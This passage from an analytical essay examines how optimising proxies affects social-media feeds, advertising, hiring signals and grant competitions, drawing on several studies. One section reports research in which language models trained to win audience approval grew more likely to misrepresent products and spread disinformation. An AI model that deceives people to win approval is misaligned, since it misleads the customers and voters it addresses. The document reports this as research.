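Both kinds of brand did better in the second year, but the overall rise was partly because more of the brands running tests sold only direct to consumers. Haus also sells the experiments it recommends, and its clients are not a random sample of advertisers. With those reservations, the reversal suggests that the right objective helps only when the estimates are good enough. A rough estimate of incremental effect can be a worse guide than an accurate prediction of purchases, especially if most people are far from certain to buy.

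### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies, shares and time spent. In 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proposed a model of how this can go wrong even if a company wants to please its users. Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The company observes only how long the user stays, which depends on both sides.

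A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose each post costs a user one unit of time, a useful post is worth two units and other posts are worth nothing. She reads all the useful posts first and then wants to stop, but after each post there is a probability *p* that she reads another on impulse. On average, she reads *p*/(1 − *p*) useless posts.

| Useful posts | Chance that impulse keeps her reading | Posts read | Net value to her |
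|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 19 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 21.5 | −1.5 |

Starting from the first row, a company can raise engagement to 19 posts by finding better material or by making the app harder to put down. Its engagement data look the same either way, but the user gains 5 units from the first change and loses 5 from the second. If the company keeps making the app harder to put down, it reaches the last row. The user would then be better off never opening the app, and if her forward-looking side recognises this, she will delete it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can rise steadily before users suddenly quit.

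In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a gap exists in practice by auditing Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets mixed together in random order. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who choose to follow angry accounts would see angry tweets under any ranking.

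The algorithm selected more emotional and partisan tweets. The table gives some of the differences from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
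| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so engagement and stated preferences both favoured the algorithm overall. The two measures differed on political tweets, where users said they would rather have had the most recent ones.

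Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's choices, and more happiness. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Users saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side as before. Their feelings about either side after reading did not differ significantly between the two rankings. If the goal includes hearing from people one disagrees with, a ranking based on stated preferences also fails to capture that part of it.

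The researchers avoided much of this problem by putting less hostile tweets first when a user liked several equally, instead of choosing among them at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving users more tweets from their own side. The analysis used a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from millions could presumably find more civil tweets from the other side.

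The audit also covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation, so the immediate reactions to tweets may fade. But an experiment on individual users can't measure what happens when everybody who posts learns which posts the algorithm favours.

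There is evidence that companies have a financial reason to tolerate the gap. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate how rude or hostile posts affect engagement and users' welfare. As the title indicates, such posts increase engagement, and social media companies earn most of their money from advertising.

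But a feed can be made less toxic without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports a test of a feed that demoted toxic posts and extremely frequent posters, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation. Researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one over two months, analysing about 20 million posts and surveying participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

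### Language models trained to win customers

A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that people have written, but a language model can write new ones to suit the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens when developers train such models to win. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

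For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model simulated 20 members of the public with different biographies, each of whom compared the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of them chose. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of both versions. They instructed the writing models to be truthful and used a separate AI model to check the results for false or harmful statements.

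These results are for text feedback. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the simulated public preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
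| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. Across the three tasks, El and Zou measured five kinds of problem in each of the two models, and nine of the ten measures got worse. The exception was disinformation on social media from Llama, which fell while the model's win rate rose, so a higher win rate doesn't always require more falsehood.

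The sales result is weaker than the headline percentages make it sound. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose 14% in relative terms, but that is about 3 more misleading pitches per 1,000. The rate before training ranged from 1.76% to 2.54% across three runs of the checking model, so the 0.32-point increase could easily be noise. Qwen's win rate in the sales task hardly improved. The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because disinformation nearly tripled and the three checks gave almost identical figures.

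Nobody bought anything in this study, so "selling more" also means winning comparisons. El and Zou showed some of the pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulation and shows that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. It does not show how they would have reacted if they had found out that the case was not silicone. Real customers can return a product, write a bad review or look up a fact, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real customers' responses might reduce the problem.

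The results also depend on how the simulation describes the public. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and education but no biography. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to mislead, but it is not a reliable guide to how often this will happen in a real market.

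### When the measure is right and customers lose

A seller that trains a model in this way may be getting exactly what it wants. Suppose the shop from the first example measures incremental profit perfectly and advertises to its occasional customers, earning $500 from 50 additional sales. If each additional buyer gets something worth $10 more than she paid, buyers gain another $500. If the advert misleads them and each gets something worth $20 less than she paid, they lose $1,000. The shop still measures a $500 profit, but it and its customers together are $500 worse off.

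A measure can perfectly serve the goal of the people using it and still harm others, which is a conflict of interest rather than a proxy failure. Kasy makes this distinction about AI in general, and argues that many supposed failures to give an algorithm the right objective are conflicts between whoever chose the objective and everybody else. His example is a social network that maximises clicks on adverts. Even if this harms teenagers' mental health or democratic politics, the algorithm is doing what it was built to do and may still be maximising the company's profit.

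The shop that wasted money on its regular customers needed a better measure, and had every reason to adopt one. But a better measure won't help customers whom a shop profits from misleading, and may help the shop find more of them. If AI halved the cost of advertising and the misleading shop reached twice as many similar people for the same money, customers would lose $2,000 instead of $1,000. The efficiency gain would double the harm, even with no error in the proxy.

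To judge such cases, Kasy adds up the effects on everyone. If a policy changes person *i*'s welfare by d*Vᵢ*, the change in social welfare is

Σ *ωᵢ* d*Vᵢ*

where the weight *ωᵢ* is how much a small gain for that person should count. With equal weights and welfare measured in dollars, misleading the shop's customers changes social welfare by −$500. It looks worse if the customers are poorer than the shop's owners and their losses count for more. Data can help to estimate the gains and losses, but choosing the weights is a political and moral decision.

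The losers may not even be customers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, describe harms and benefits to people outside an optimiser's objective as externalities, the economist's term for effects on third parties. A harm of this kind is an external cost. They propose adding externalities to the objective, so that an organisation minimises

(cost to its own goals) + *γ* × (harm to others) − *δ* × (benefit to others)

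The numbers *γ* and *δ* set how much those effects count. A tax on harm can work similarly, because it makes the organisation pay for costs it would otherwise ignore.

An example from Nokhiz and colleagues shows that the same decision can involve both problems. A company assigns staff time slots at the water cooler to reduce waiting, and they stop meeting there by chance. If their work suffers because they no longer exchange ideas, the company has damaged its own goal by leaving something out of the measure. If they work just as well but enjoy their jobs less, the company may see no reason to change. Nokhiz and colleagues also warn that effects can build up over time, for example if lower morale eventually damages the company.

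In markets, such delayed effects are the main reason to expect a conflict of interest to correct itself. Customers who feel cheated leave, as users do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when an app becomes too compelling. A company that looks far enough ahead will treat some of the harm to them as a loss to itself. This correction is weaker when buyers can't tell they were misled, and it hardly protects third parties, who have no purchases to withdraw. Someone who never uses a social network can still be affected by an election in which its users believed false posts.

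Kasy therefore doubts that voluntary ethics will do much when it conflicts with profit. He looks to regulators, unions, journalists and consumer boycotts to change what is profitable, and ultimately to democratic control over what algorithms maximise. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on that law. OpenAI's system blocked them from training one of its models on election material, but they met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

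Advertising platforms also have a conflict of interest with their own clients. When a bad proxy leads an advertiser to pay for purchases that would have happened anyway, the advertiser wastes money but the platform still receives it. Meta's new setting shows that a platform may nevertheless help to fix the measure, perhaps because advertisers who run their own experiments can take their budgets elsewhere.

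### What efficient targeting does for customers and small firms

Customers would not necessarily be better off if companies knew less about them. Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, although they disliked the political posts it selected. Advertising also has to fund many free services, so users may see more adverts if the adverts become less relevant.

The strongest evidence for targeting comes from a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It measured the value of data on people's activity on other websites and apps, which Meta uses to predict who will buy. Without these data, the typical cost of gaining an additional customer rose by about 30%, and small advertisers lost most. The experiment counted only customers who bought because of the adverts, so predicting purchases can bring large real gains even though it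 is an imperfect guide to whom adverts will persuade. A new company with few regular customers also risks wasting less money on adverts to people who would have bought anyway.

Some of an advertiser's additional sales come at the expense of its rivals. But customers can still benefit if targeting helps a small company with a better or cheaper product find them, or if they learn about something they would not have known to look for.

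Personalised prices divide customers more sharply. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website, and used machine learning to estimate how much different businesses would pay for its service. They calculated that personalised prices would raise its profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less than under that single price, but the others would pay so much more that customers as a group would be worse off. The company would be measuring its profit accurately, but whether personalised pricing would be an improvement depends on who the customers paying more are and how much their losses should count.

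## Recruitment: signals that inform because they are costly

Businesses that pay ZipRecruiter want people who will do a job well, but they have to choose among applications. Writing a cover letter about the employer's own project used to take time and thought, so people who doubted they could do the job had less reason to write one. An employer could therefore learn something about an applicant from the letter, even if the job involved no writing. AI can now produce such a letter in seconds.

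A signal is a costly action from which other people infer a quality they can't see. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, with education as his main example. Because a signal informs through its cost, reducing that cost can destroy the information even if every applicant tells the truth.

### A bar that only able workers clear

Suppose employers can't tell able workers from less able ones, and any worker they treat as able gains 1. Each unit of tailoring an application to the job costs an able worker *cₕ* = 0.5 and a less able one *cₗ* = 1.5, perhaps because less able workers take longer to understand what the job involves. Employers treat workers as able if their tailoring reaches a certain level.

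A less able worker will not try to reach the bar if doing so costs at least 1, so the bar has to be at least 1/1.5, or two thirds of a unit. An able worker will reach a bar as high as 1/0.5, or 2 units. Any bar between these limits separates the two groups. The lowest one costs an able worker 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, or *cₕ*/*cₗ* in general.

| | Cost per unit, able | Cost per unit, less able | Lowest bar that separates them | What an able worker pays |
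|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both costs halved | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Only the able workers' cost halved | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Only the less able workers' cost halved | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Both costs equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | None | – |

If AI halves both costs, less able workers can meet the old tailoring requirement at a cost of 0.5, so employers have to double it to deter them. Able workers then do twice as much tailoring and their total cost is still a third, so the efficiency gain saves them nothing. If AI makes the two costs equal, any requirement that able workers find worth meeting is also worth meeting for the others. The ratio of the two costs therefore determines whether tailoring still distinguishes able workers, and how much it costs them.

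Employers also can't keep raising the standard, because a letter can only be so well tailored. If a perfect letter contains 1 unit of tailoring, employers can't ask for 1.33, so halving both costs destroys the signal even though their ratio hasn't changed.

Losing a signal can be good. If employers can't tell workers apart and 80% of them are able, competition would give each worker an expected 0.8. Able workers kept only 0.67 after paying for the signal, so everybody gains when it disappears. If only half the workers are able, the able get 0.5 and are worse off, but workers as a group still save what they spent on signalling. The loss does harm when employers hire only some applicants, or need able people in particular jobs, and choose the wrong people.

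### When AI helps some applicants more than others

Real applicants don't fall into two groups, and AI helps some of them more than others. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a pitch, such as a cover letter or business plan, whose quality depends on the sender's expertise, effort, luck and personal boost from AI. The reader's average squared error in judging expertise is

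(1 − *ρ*²)*σ*²

where *σ*² is the variance of expertise and *ρ* is its correlation with the quality of the pitch.

Suppose expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the average error is 0.5. If AI adds boosts that also have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.67, because employers can't tell who got a large boost. If the boosts have a correlation of −0.5 with expertise, so that AI mostly helps weak applicants, the error is 0.88. With a correlation of +0.5, it falls to 0.44, and employers judge applicants better than they did before AI. A boost of the same size for everyone would change nothing, since employers could subtract it, as the statistician does in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

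Cowgill and colleagues tested the model by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT increased these evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier information such as background checks. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts considerably more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. The experiments measured how well evaluators recognised expertise, but not how well new employees went on to work.

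### What cover letters revealed before AI

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written proposals as a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers from around the world reply with a price and a proposal. They collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250, with 2.7 million applications, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score the proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to whether the worker had read the job post, understood the task and avoided stock phrases.

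Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $149. Employers valued the tailoring itself but put no clear value on the more general qualities that the model also scored, such as correct English and a list of relevant skills, which a worker could write once and paste into every application.

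Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal. But those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and this was also true when Galdin and Silbert compared different applications by the same worker. Among hired workers, those whose proposals scored three points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. That outcome is a fairly close measure of a good match, although it covers only workers who got the job.

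In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that wrote proposals for them. These proposals scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that workers spent longer on scored lower. By 2024, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in the score only as much as a $15 cut in price, and the score no longer predicted a five-star result.

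Proposals' scores varied more than before ChatGPT, but the variation no longer reflected effort. Effort still predicted five-star results almost as well as it had before, so employers still had reason to look for it but could no longer see it in the proposals.

### Who gains and loses in a simulated market

All of these records of what people did don't show whether the signal's failure led employers to hire worse workers, because AI also changed the work and the number of applications, which averaged 29 per job before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated removing the signal while keeping everything else the same.

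They estimated each worker's ability from the effort put into an application and the price asked, assuming, as Spence did, that more able workers find this effort easier. The table compares the simulated market with and without proposals.

| Outcome | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth for ability | 19% lower |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth | 14% higher |
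| Average pay for a job | 5% lower |
| Share of jobs filled | 1.5% lower |
| Workers' total gains from the market | 4% lower |
| Employers' total gains | Less than 1% higher |
| Combined gains | 1% lower |

Employers hire worse workers but pay them less, so the overall effect on employers is small. Workers lose more, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Most of the damage is a transfer from able workers to less able ones. A manager who tracked only employers' satisfaction or the number of jobs filled would miss this transfer.

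The size of that transfer depends on what able workers charge. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, ability correlates at 0.19 with the cost of doing the job, perhaps because able workers have better uses for their time. Without the signal, workers compete on price, and the cheapest are slightly less able on average. Workers who are both able and expensive lose the most, and their hiring falls by 24%. If able workers had also been the cheapest, employers choosing on price would have hired many of them anyway.

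Actual prices give this simulation little support so far. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's data were about as sensitive to price after ChatGPT as before. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found that price became more important, and workers' skills and experience less so, in the kinds of freelance work most exposed to AI. But that could happen without any loss of information if AI supplies part of the expertise, because employers then have less reason to pay a person for it.

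### Employers turn to work histories

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website more closely around the time the writing tool arrived. They used 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023, and measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between an application and the job post. Only workers on certain membership plans had the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers without it.

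Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters gained most, which weakens tailoring as a signal. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with promising applicants) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

The 52% fall is in how much an employer's interest rises with each unit of tailoring, and AI could have caused it just by widening the range of tailoring scores. Cui and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the variation in callbacks that tailoring explained, which fell by 64%. That share was tiny to begin with, since most applications to any job fail.

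Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they gave about 36% less weight to tailoring even in letters written without it. Workers who still wrote their own letters therefore lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, compared with 28% for those who hadn't. Both groups reacted within a month, probably too soon to have learned from disappointing hires.

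Employers relied more on work histories in place of letters. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, rose by 22%. AI can't easily fake a record of finished jobs, but newcomers have none, so this change may favour established workers whatever their ability.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to interviews, hires or completed work. They suggest that work histories partly replaced the lost information. But hiring rates also barely change in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where the share of jobs filled falls only from 40.9% to 40.2% while able workers lose many jobs to less able ones. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation and the other facts employers can see about a worker explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, work histories are a poor replacement.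 Stable wages are harder to reconcile with the simulation, though Cui and colleagues covered only the first months, when letters still carried some information. Settling the question would require measuring the ability of workers hired before and after the tool arrived, by some means other than their applications.

The tool may not have helped its users much either. Access to it raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate did not hold up in Cui and colleagues' checks. In two field experiments with cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The models mostly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written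 themselves.

More than three quarters of the AI-written letters on Freelancer.com went out within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on an application, its chance of success was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the difference. But the result suggests that effort can still show in a letter that began as an AI draft.

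### Writing help that made résumés clearer

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a better result from a randomised trial of an earlier kind of software. The trial included 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that underlined mistakes and clumsy phrases in their résumés and suggested corrections, but could not write a résumé for them.

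The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and passed the site's checks. Those with the software made 5% fewer errors. About 3.1% of the control group found work in their first month, and the software raised this share by 8%. Those hired with the software earned 10% more per hour, about $19 instead of $17, though this difference was only just statistically significant. People with the software had not applied for more jobs or asked for higher pay.

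Employers' private ratings of the workers they hired averaged 8.56 out of 10 with the software and 8.63 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers were also about as likely to hire the same person again. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the software should have misled employers into hiring worse workers, which would have lowered both measures. Wiles and colleagues conclude that better writing mainly helps employers understand what applicants can do. In their model, a clear résumé helps able workers show their skills but doesn't help less able workers, who lack those skills. Help with writing then has the effect shown in the third row of the table on Spence's model, where signalling costs fall only for able workers.

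Private ratings after a finished job are a close proxy for a good match, but they are a weak test here because most people who found work with the software would have found it anyway. Any bad hires that the software caused would therefore be hard to see in the average. If the additional hires had been one standard deviation worse, or 2.4 points, the average would have fallen by only 0.18 points. In the trial, the average fell by an estimated 0.08 points, with a margin of error of about 0.16 either way. Taken at face value, the averages imply a rating of about 7.6 for the additional hires. Wiles and colleagues put the probability of a gap as large as 2.4 points below 10%, but a smaller gap is quite possible.

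The new hires may also have taken jobs from other people on the site. The trial could not measure this, so it doesn't show whether the market as a whole filled more jobs. Applicants who used the software still decided what to say about themselves, which they would not do if a program wrote the whole letter.

### Job posts that cost almost nothing to write

Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI should do better when the writer wants to inform the reader rather than persuade them, as in job descriptions. An employer gains little from attracting people who can't do the job, so AI help with describing it might improve matches.

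In June and July 2023, an online labour market ran an experiment in which it randomly offered some first-time employers an AI-written draft of their job post. The employer described the job in a sentence or two and could edit the result. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) reports a sample of 181,962 employers. Three quarters of those offered a draft accepted it, and MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that most of them used it without editing.

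The updated results appear in Wiles and Horton (2025), *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*. Employers with the tool spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they did not make more hires. Each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which almost exactly offset the increase in posts (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01).

Some of the additional employers had little intention of hiring and only wanted to see who would apply. The posts also became vaguer. In MIT Sloan's example, a request for four years' experience with two named programming languages might become one for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. The tool made descriptions easier to write, but only the employer knew what the job required, and many no longer made the effort to specify it.

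Job posts had also been a signal. Before AI, employers who spent longer on a post wrote longer ones, and applicants took length as evidence that the employer was serious about hiring. AI drafts were all about the same length, and the posts employers had spent least time on now attracted more applicants. Wiles and Horton estimate that the effort jobseekers wasted on each post was worth six times the time it saved employers. Employers had no reason to count this externality, so three quarters of them could sensibly accept a tool that made the market worse. Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar for each draft, to deter those who don't mean to hire.

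The number of hires is a less direct measure of match quality than the ratings in the résumé trial, because it doesn't show how well people worked. This hardly affects the conclusion about jobseekers, who lost time on applications whether or not the hires were good.

### AI that asks the questions

An employer can also use AI to collect information instead of waiting for applicants to send it. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test.

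The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work. The share of all applicants who were still in the job after 30 days was 17% higher. Because this share rose by almost as much as the number of people starting, the additional recruits must have been about as likely to stay for a month as the others.

Staying for a month is a better proxy for a good match than getting an offer, though it doesn't measure how well someone deals with customers. Transcripts help to explain the result because they show that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the decision. AI made it cheaper for the employer to ask questions, but applicants still had to answer on the spot, with little time to improve each reply, so their answers remained informative. That might change if applicants had software that supplied answers during the interview.

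When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI, but these people had already applied. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes another field experiment, in which 4,562 jobseekers read different descriptions of how a service would match them with employers. About a quarter fewer took part when the description said AI would do the matching than when it mentioned human matching or didn't specify. An employer who measures only the people who reach the interview misses those who were put off earlier.

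### Learning about unfamiliar candidates

Software that chooses whom to interview has a similar limitation. It usually learns from the careers of people the company has already hired, so it has little data on applicants from backgrounds the company has rarely considered. If the software always picks the applicants with the highest predicted success, the company never learns whether the predictions about the rest were wrong.

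Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman (2020) built a screening program that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score. Suppose the program predicts a 30% chance of success for a graduate of a familiar university, give or take 2 points, and 25% for a graduate of an unfamiliar one, give or take 10. A program without the bonus would interview the first. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the scores become 32 and 35, and the second gets the interview. Whatever the outcome, it improves the program's later predictions and shrinks the bonus for similar applicants.

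The researchers tested the idea on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Both their exploring program and an ordinary one picked candidates who were more likely than the recruiters' choices to be hired after an interview. Black and Hispanic applicants had made up about a tenth of those selected. The ordinary program would have at least halved that share, while the exploring program would have more than doubled it.

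These selections are simulated. The company did not use the program, and the researchers had to estimate how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. Passing the company's interviews and taking the job is also a proxy, since interviewers may share the recruiters' blind spots. Still, the program shows how prediction that takes little effort can improve a measure. Choosing the most uncertain candidates would be dangerous if the score were the final decision, because it would favour candidates whose scores had large errors, as happens in the searches with corrupt scores. Here, an interview follows and catches many of the mistakes.

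### When software reads what software wrote

Many employers now have a language model read applications first, and such models tend to prefer their own writing. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) compared résumés written by people with versions written by several models, and simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Their main result, quoted in BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*, was that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who submitted a résumé written by a person. If 10% of applicants with human-written résumés were shortlisted, 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be.

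A screening model that scores résumés in its own style higher does more harm than the loss of a signal. When AI makes tailoring equally easy for everyone, employers can learn to ignore tailoring, as those on Freelancer.com began to do, but such a model keeps rewarding applicants for the software they happened to use. Applicants then have a reason to find out which model an employer uses and polish their résumés with it, which is gaming because the work they can do stays the same. The advantage would shrink if everybody used the same model, but then résumés would differ less and the choice would depend more on chance.

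The shortlists in this research were simulated, and a company might still correct the error at interview if it invites enough people. Xu and colleagues also cut the bias by more than half with simple measures that target the models' ability to recognise their own text. But an employer has to know about the bias to use these measures, and the shortlist alone won't reveal it, because rejected applicants never get a chance to show what they can do.

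Recruiters who read applications themselves might notice that good people are missing. But NYU's *Hiring Is Now AI Vs. AI* summarises research by Rosanna Bellini, Emily Black and Sajel Surati, who found that AI in recruitment brings only marginal efficiency gains while recruiters lose skill and meaningful oversight of decisions. This evidence is less precise than the adenoma counts from the Polish colonoscopy centres, and a recruiter's skill is harder to measure than a doctor's detection rate. An employer could check for a similar decline by regularly giving recruiters a random batch of applications without the software's scores. It could then interview some of the people whom only the recruiters or only the software would have chosen, and track how well those hired perform.

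## Scientific publishing: competition for fixed places

After ChatGPT appeared, the average job on Freelancer.com attracted about twice as many applications but still went to one worker. Much of science works the same way. A funder with money for 20 projects supports 20, however many proposals it receives, and a university with one vacancy appoints one person, however many papers the candidates have written. Economists call a competition for a fixed number of prizes a contest.

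People want sound knowledge from science, and funders and universities use papers, citations and grants as proxies for it. AI makes papers and proposals much easier to write, but it doesn't create more grants or professorships.

### Why cheaper proposals may save nothing

The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model of a contest in 1980. Suppose *n* laboratories compete for a grant worth *V*, each proposal costs *c* to write, and a laboratory's chance of winning is its share of all the proposals. A laboratory that writes *x* of the *X* proposals can expect a profit of

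*Vx*/*X* − *cx*

One more proposal raises its chance by about (*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it keeps writing until *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² has fallen to *c*. If the laboratories are all alike, *X* = *nx*, and each of them writes

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*)

proposals. Multiplying by *c* and by *n* gives their total spending, (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, which does not depend on the cost of a proposal.

Suppose ten laboratories compete for a grant of 1,000,000 and each proposal costs 10,000 to write. Each laboratory writes 9 proposals, so together they write 90 and spend 900,000. A tenth proposal would raise a laboratory's chance of winning from 10% to 10.99%, which is worth about 9,900, slightly less than the proposal costs. If AI halves the cost to 5,000, the tenth proposal and several more become worth writing. Each laboratory now writes 18, so the total doubles to 180 and they still spend 900,000.

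Laboratories still have a strong reason to adopt AI. If only one of them can write proposals at a cost of 5,000 each, it will write about 50 while the others write 5 each, and it will win 53% of the time. Its expected profit rises from 10,000 to about 277,000, and each rival's falls below 3,000. Once all ten use AI, each laboratory's expected profit returns to 10,000.

Reviewers have twice as many proposals to read. If each takes 2,000 worth of their time, this external cost rises from 180,000 to 360,000. But the extra proposals may also benefit people other than their writers, for example by giving the funder better projects to choose from. Making proposals or papers cheaper to write therefore helps only if an extra one is worth more to others than it costs them to review.

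The result still holds under some changes to the model. If a laboratory's chances depended on the square root of the number of proposals it wrote, total spending would halve, but *c* would still cancel out. The result fails if something limits how much each competitor can submit, as the preprint server arXiv now does. Faster writing then saves time, because nobody can use that time to write more.

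### Better proposals instead of more of them

When a funder accepts only one proposal from each scientist, scientists compete by making that proposal stronger. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model this version of the contest in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. Scientists have ideas of differing value *v*, which the funder cannot observe. A strong proposal takes less time to write if the idea is good, so the strength of a proposal signals the value of the idea. If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, every scientist whose idea is above a threshold *v*\* writes a proposal just strong enough to deter scientists with ideas below the threshold from applying.

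In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, a given proposal takes half as much time if the idea is twice as good. A successful applicant then gives up research worth

(*v*₀ + *v*\*) × *v*\*/*v*

where *v*₀ is the private benefit of winning a grant, such as promotion. The speed of writing does not appear in this formula. If AI halves the time needed for a proposal of any given strength, applicants have to write stronger ones, and they lose as much research time as before.

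The table applies the formula to their baseline figures, in which the best idea is worth 1 and good ideas are rarer than poor ones. All amounts are averages per funded project.

| Share of scientists funded | Value of the funded research | Research lost to writing, no private benefit | Research lost to writing, private benefit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

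In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a more selective funder supports better projects, but the waste grows faster than the quality. If winning also brings promotion, a scheme that funds 15% of scientists uses up more research than it pays for, though the figures are illustrative. Mistakes by reviewers reduce the waste, because the best applicants then gain less from polishing their proposals further.

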